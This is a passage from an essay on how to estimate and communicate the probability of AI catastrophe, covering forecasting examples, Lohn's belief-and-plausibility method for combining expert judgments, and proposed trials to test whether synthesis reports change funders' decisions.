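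In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, but nobody can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander was happy to look for policies that help when the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help when it is high. This is a good objection. Everyone can support a measure that is worth adopting even at zero risk, whatever their own estimate. But a government that adopted only such measures would in effect be acting on a low estimate without stating one, because it would reject every precaution that is justified only by the risk of catastrophe, even if the true risk were 20%.

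*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, defends the numbers but treats their exact spread as less important. For policymakers, much of the value lies in identifying what would come before a catastrophe, deciding how much risk is unacceptable, and watching the numbers change. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But they could follow troop movements week by week, and there may be no equally clear signs of AI catastrophe.

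The reply also gives an example of someone who puts the risk at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times the person's estimate. The example accidentally illustrates an advantage of numbers, since a reader could not have caught the inconsistency if it had said only that the risk was "very low" and the attack "unlikely".

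Lohn would keep probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He gives the example of a die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six definitely has a star, which he calls a belief of 17%. Only two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is four in six, or 67%. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 33%, because one of the three sides seen has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility represents what you don't know.

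In Lohn's scheme, a person divides 100% between evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for as a share of all the evidence. He shows that the two groups of 2023 could in principle have been equally convinced by the case for catastrophe, even though their initial estimates differed by a factor of 250:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
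|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

If these were their real views, another report on the case for catastrophe would not address the disagreement, because the groups would differ only over the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim they were. He thinks the groups' reasons suggest different levels of belief, and nobody asked them the extra question that would settle it. The figures also depend on how an analyst turns ignorance into a probability. If the analyst counted ignorance as half for and half against catastrophe, the same two rows would give 25% and 50%, and most of the disagreement would disappear without anyone changing their mind.

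The extra questions can matter a great deal when a funder combines several opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 32%. If those shares reflect evidence against it, a standard rule gives about 4%. Both results assume that the experts have separate evidence. Lohn recommends another method for people who have read the same articles, which better describes most participants in this debate.

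Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence can produce strange results and that people may have no better idea of their ignorance than of the probability. His method also doesn't tell policymakers what to do. One who acts on plausibility would be alarmed by both groups' answers in the table, while one who acts on belief would be alarmed by neither. He notes that high plausibility could lead to more aggressive policies. But asking two additional questions would take almost no effort, and the answers would show whether a new report should concentrate on the case for catastrophe, the case against it, or the gaps in knowledge.

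### Results that would change the value of more synthesis

A randomised trial would provide the most useful evidence. Researchers could give a report to half of a group of officials and grant-makers immediately and to the other half six months later, and compare the two halves' decisions and estimates in the meantime. If 2% of people would change a relevant decision without the report and 10% would after reading it, researchers would need about 135 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many suitable people may be hard to find, but a trial with new staff or students could at least measure whether newcomers' estimates change. If their estimates changed but had returned to their original values six months later, the case for writing reports for newcomers would be much weaker.

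Before commissioning another report, funders could write down the probability of AI catastrophe at which they would start or stop each large grant. If they would make the same grants at 1% as at 20%, better estimates would be of little use to them. If several funders have estimates close to a threshold, a report that moves those estimates by even two percentage points could be worth its cost.

New estimates from the participants in the 2023 discussion would also help. If the two groups have moved closer since the incidents of 2026, events are narrowing the disagreement and another synthesis has less to add. If they have moved further apart because they interpret those incidents differently, a report on that difference would address something that neither Carlsmith's reviewers nor the 2023 discussion could have addressed.
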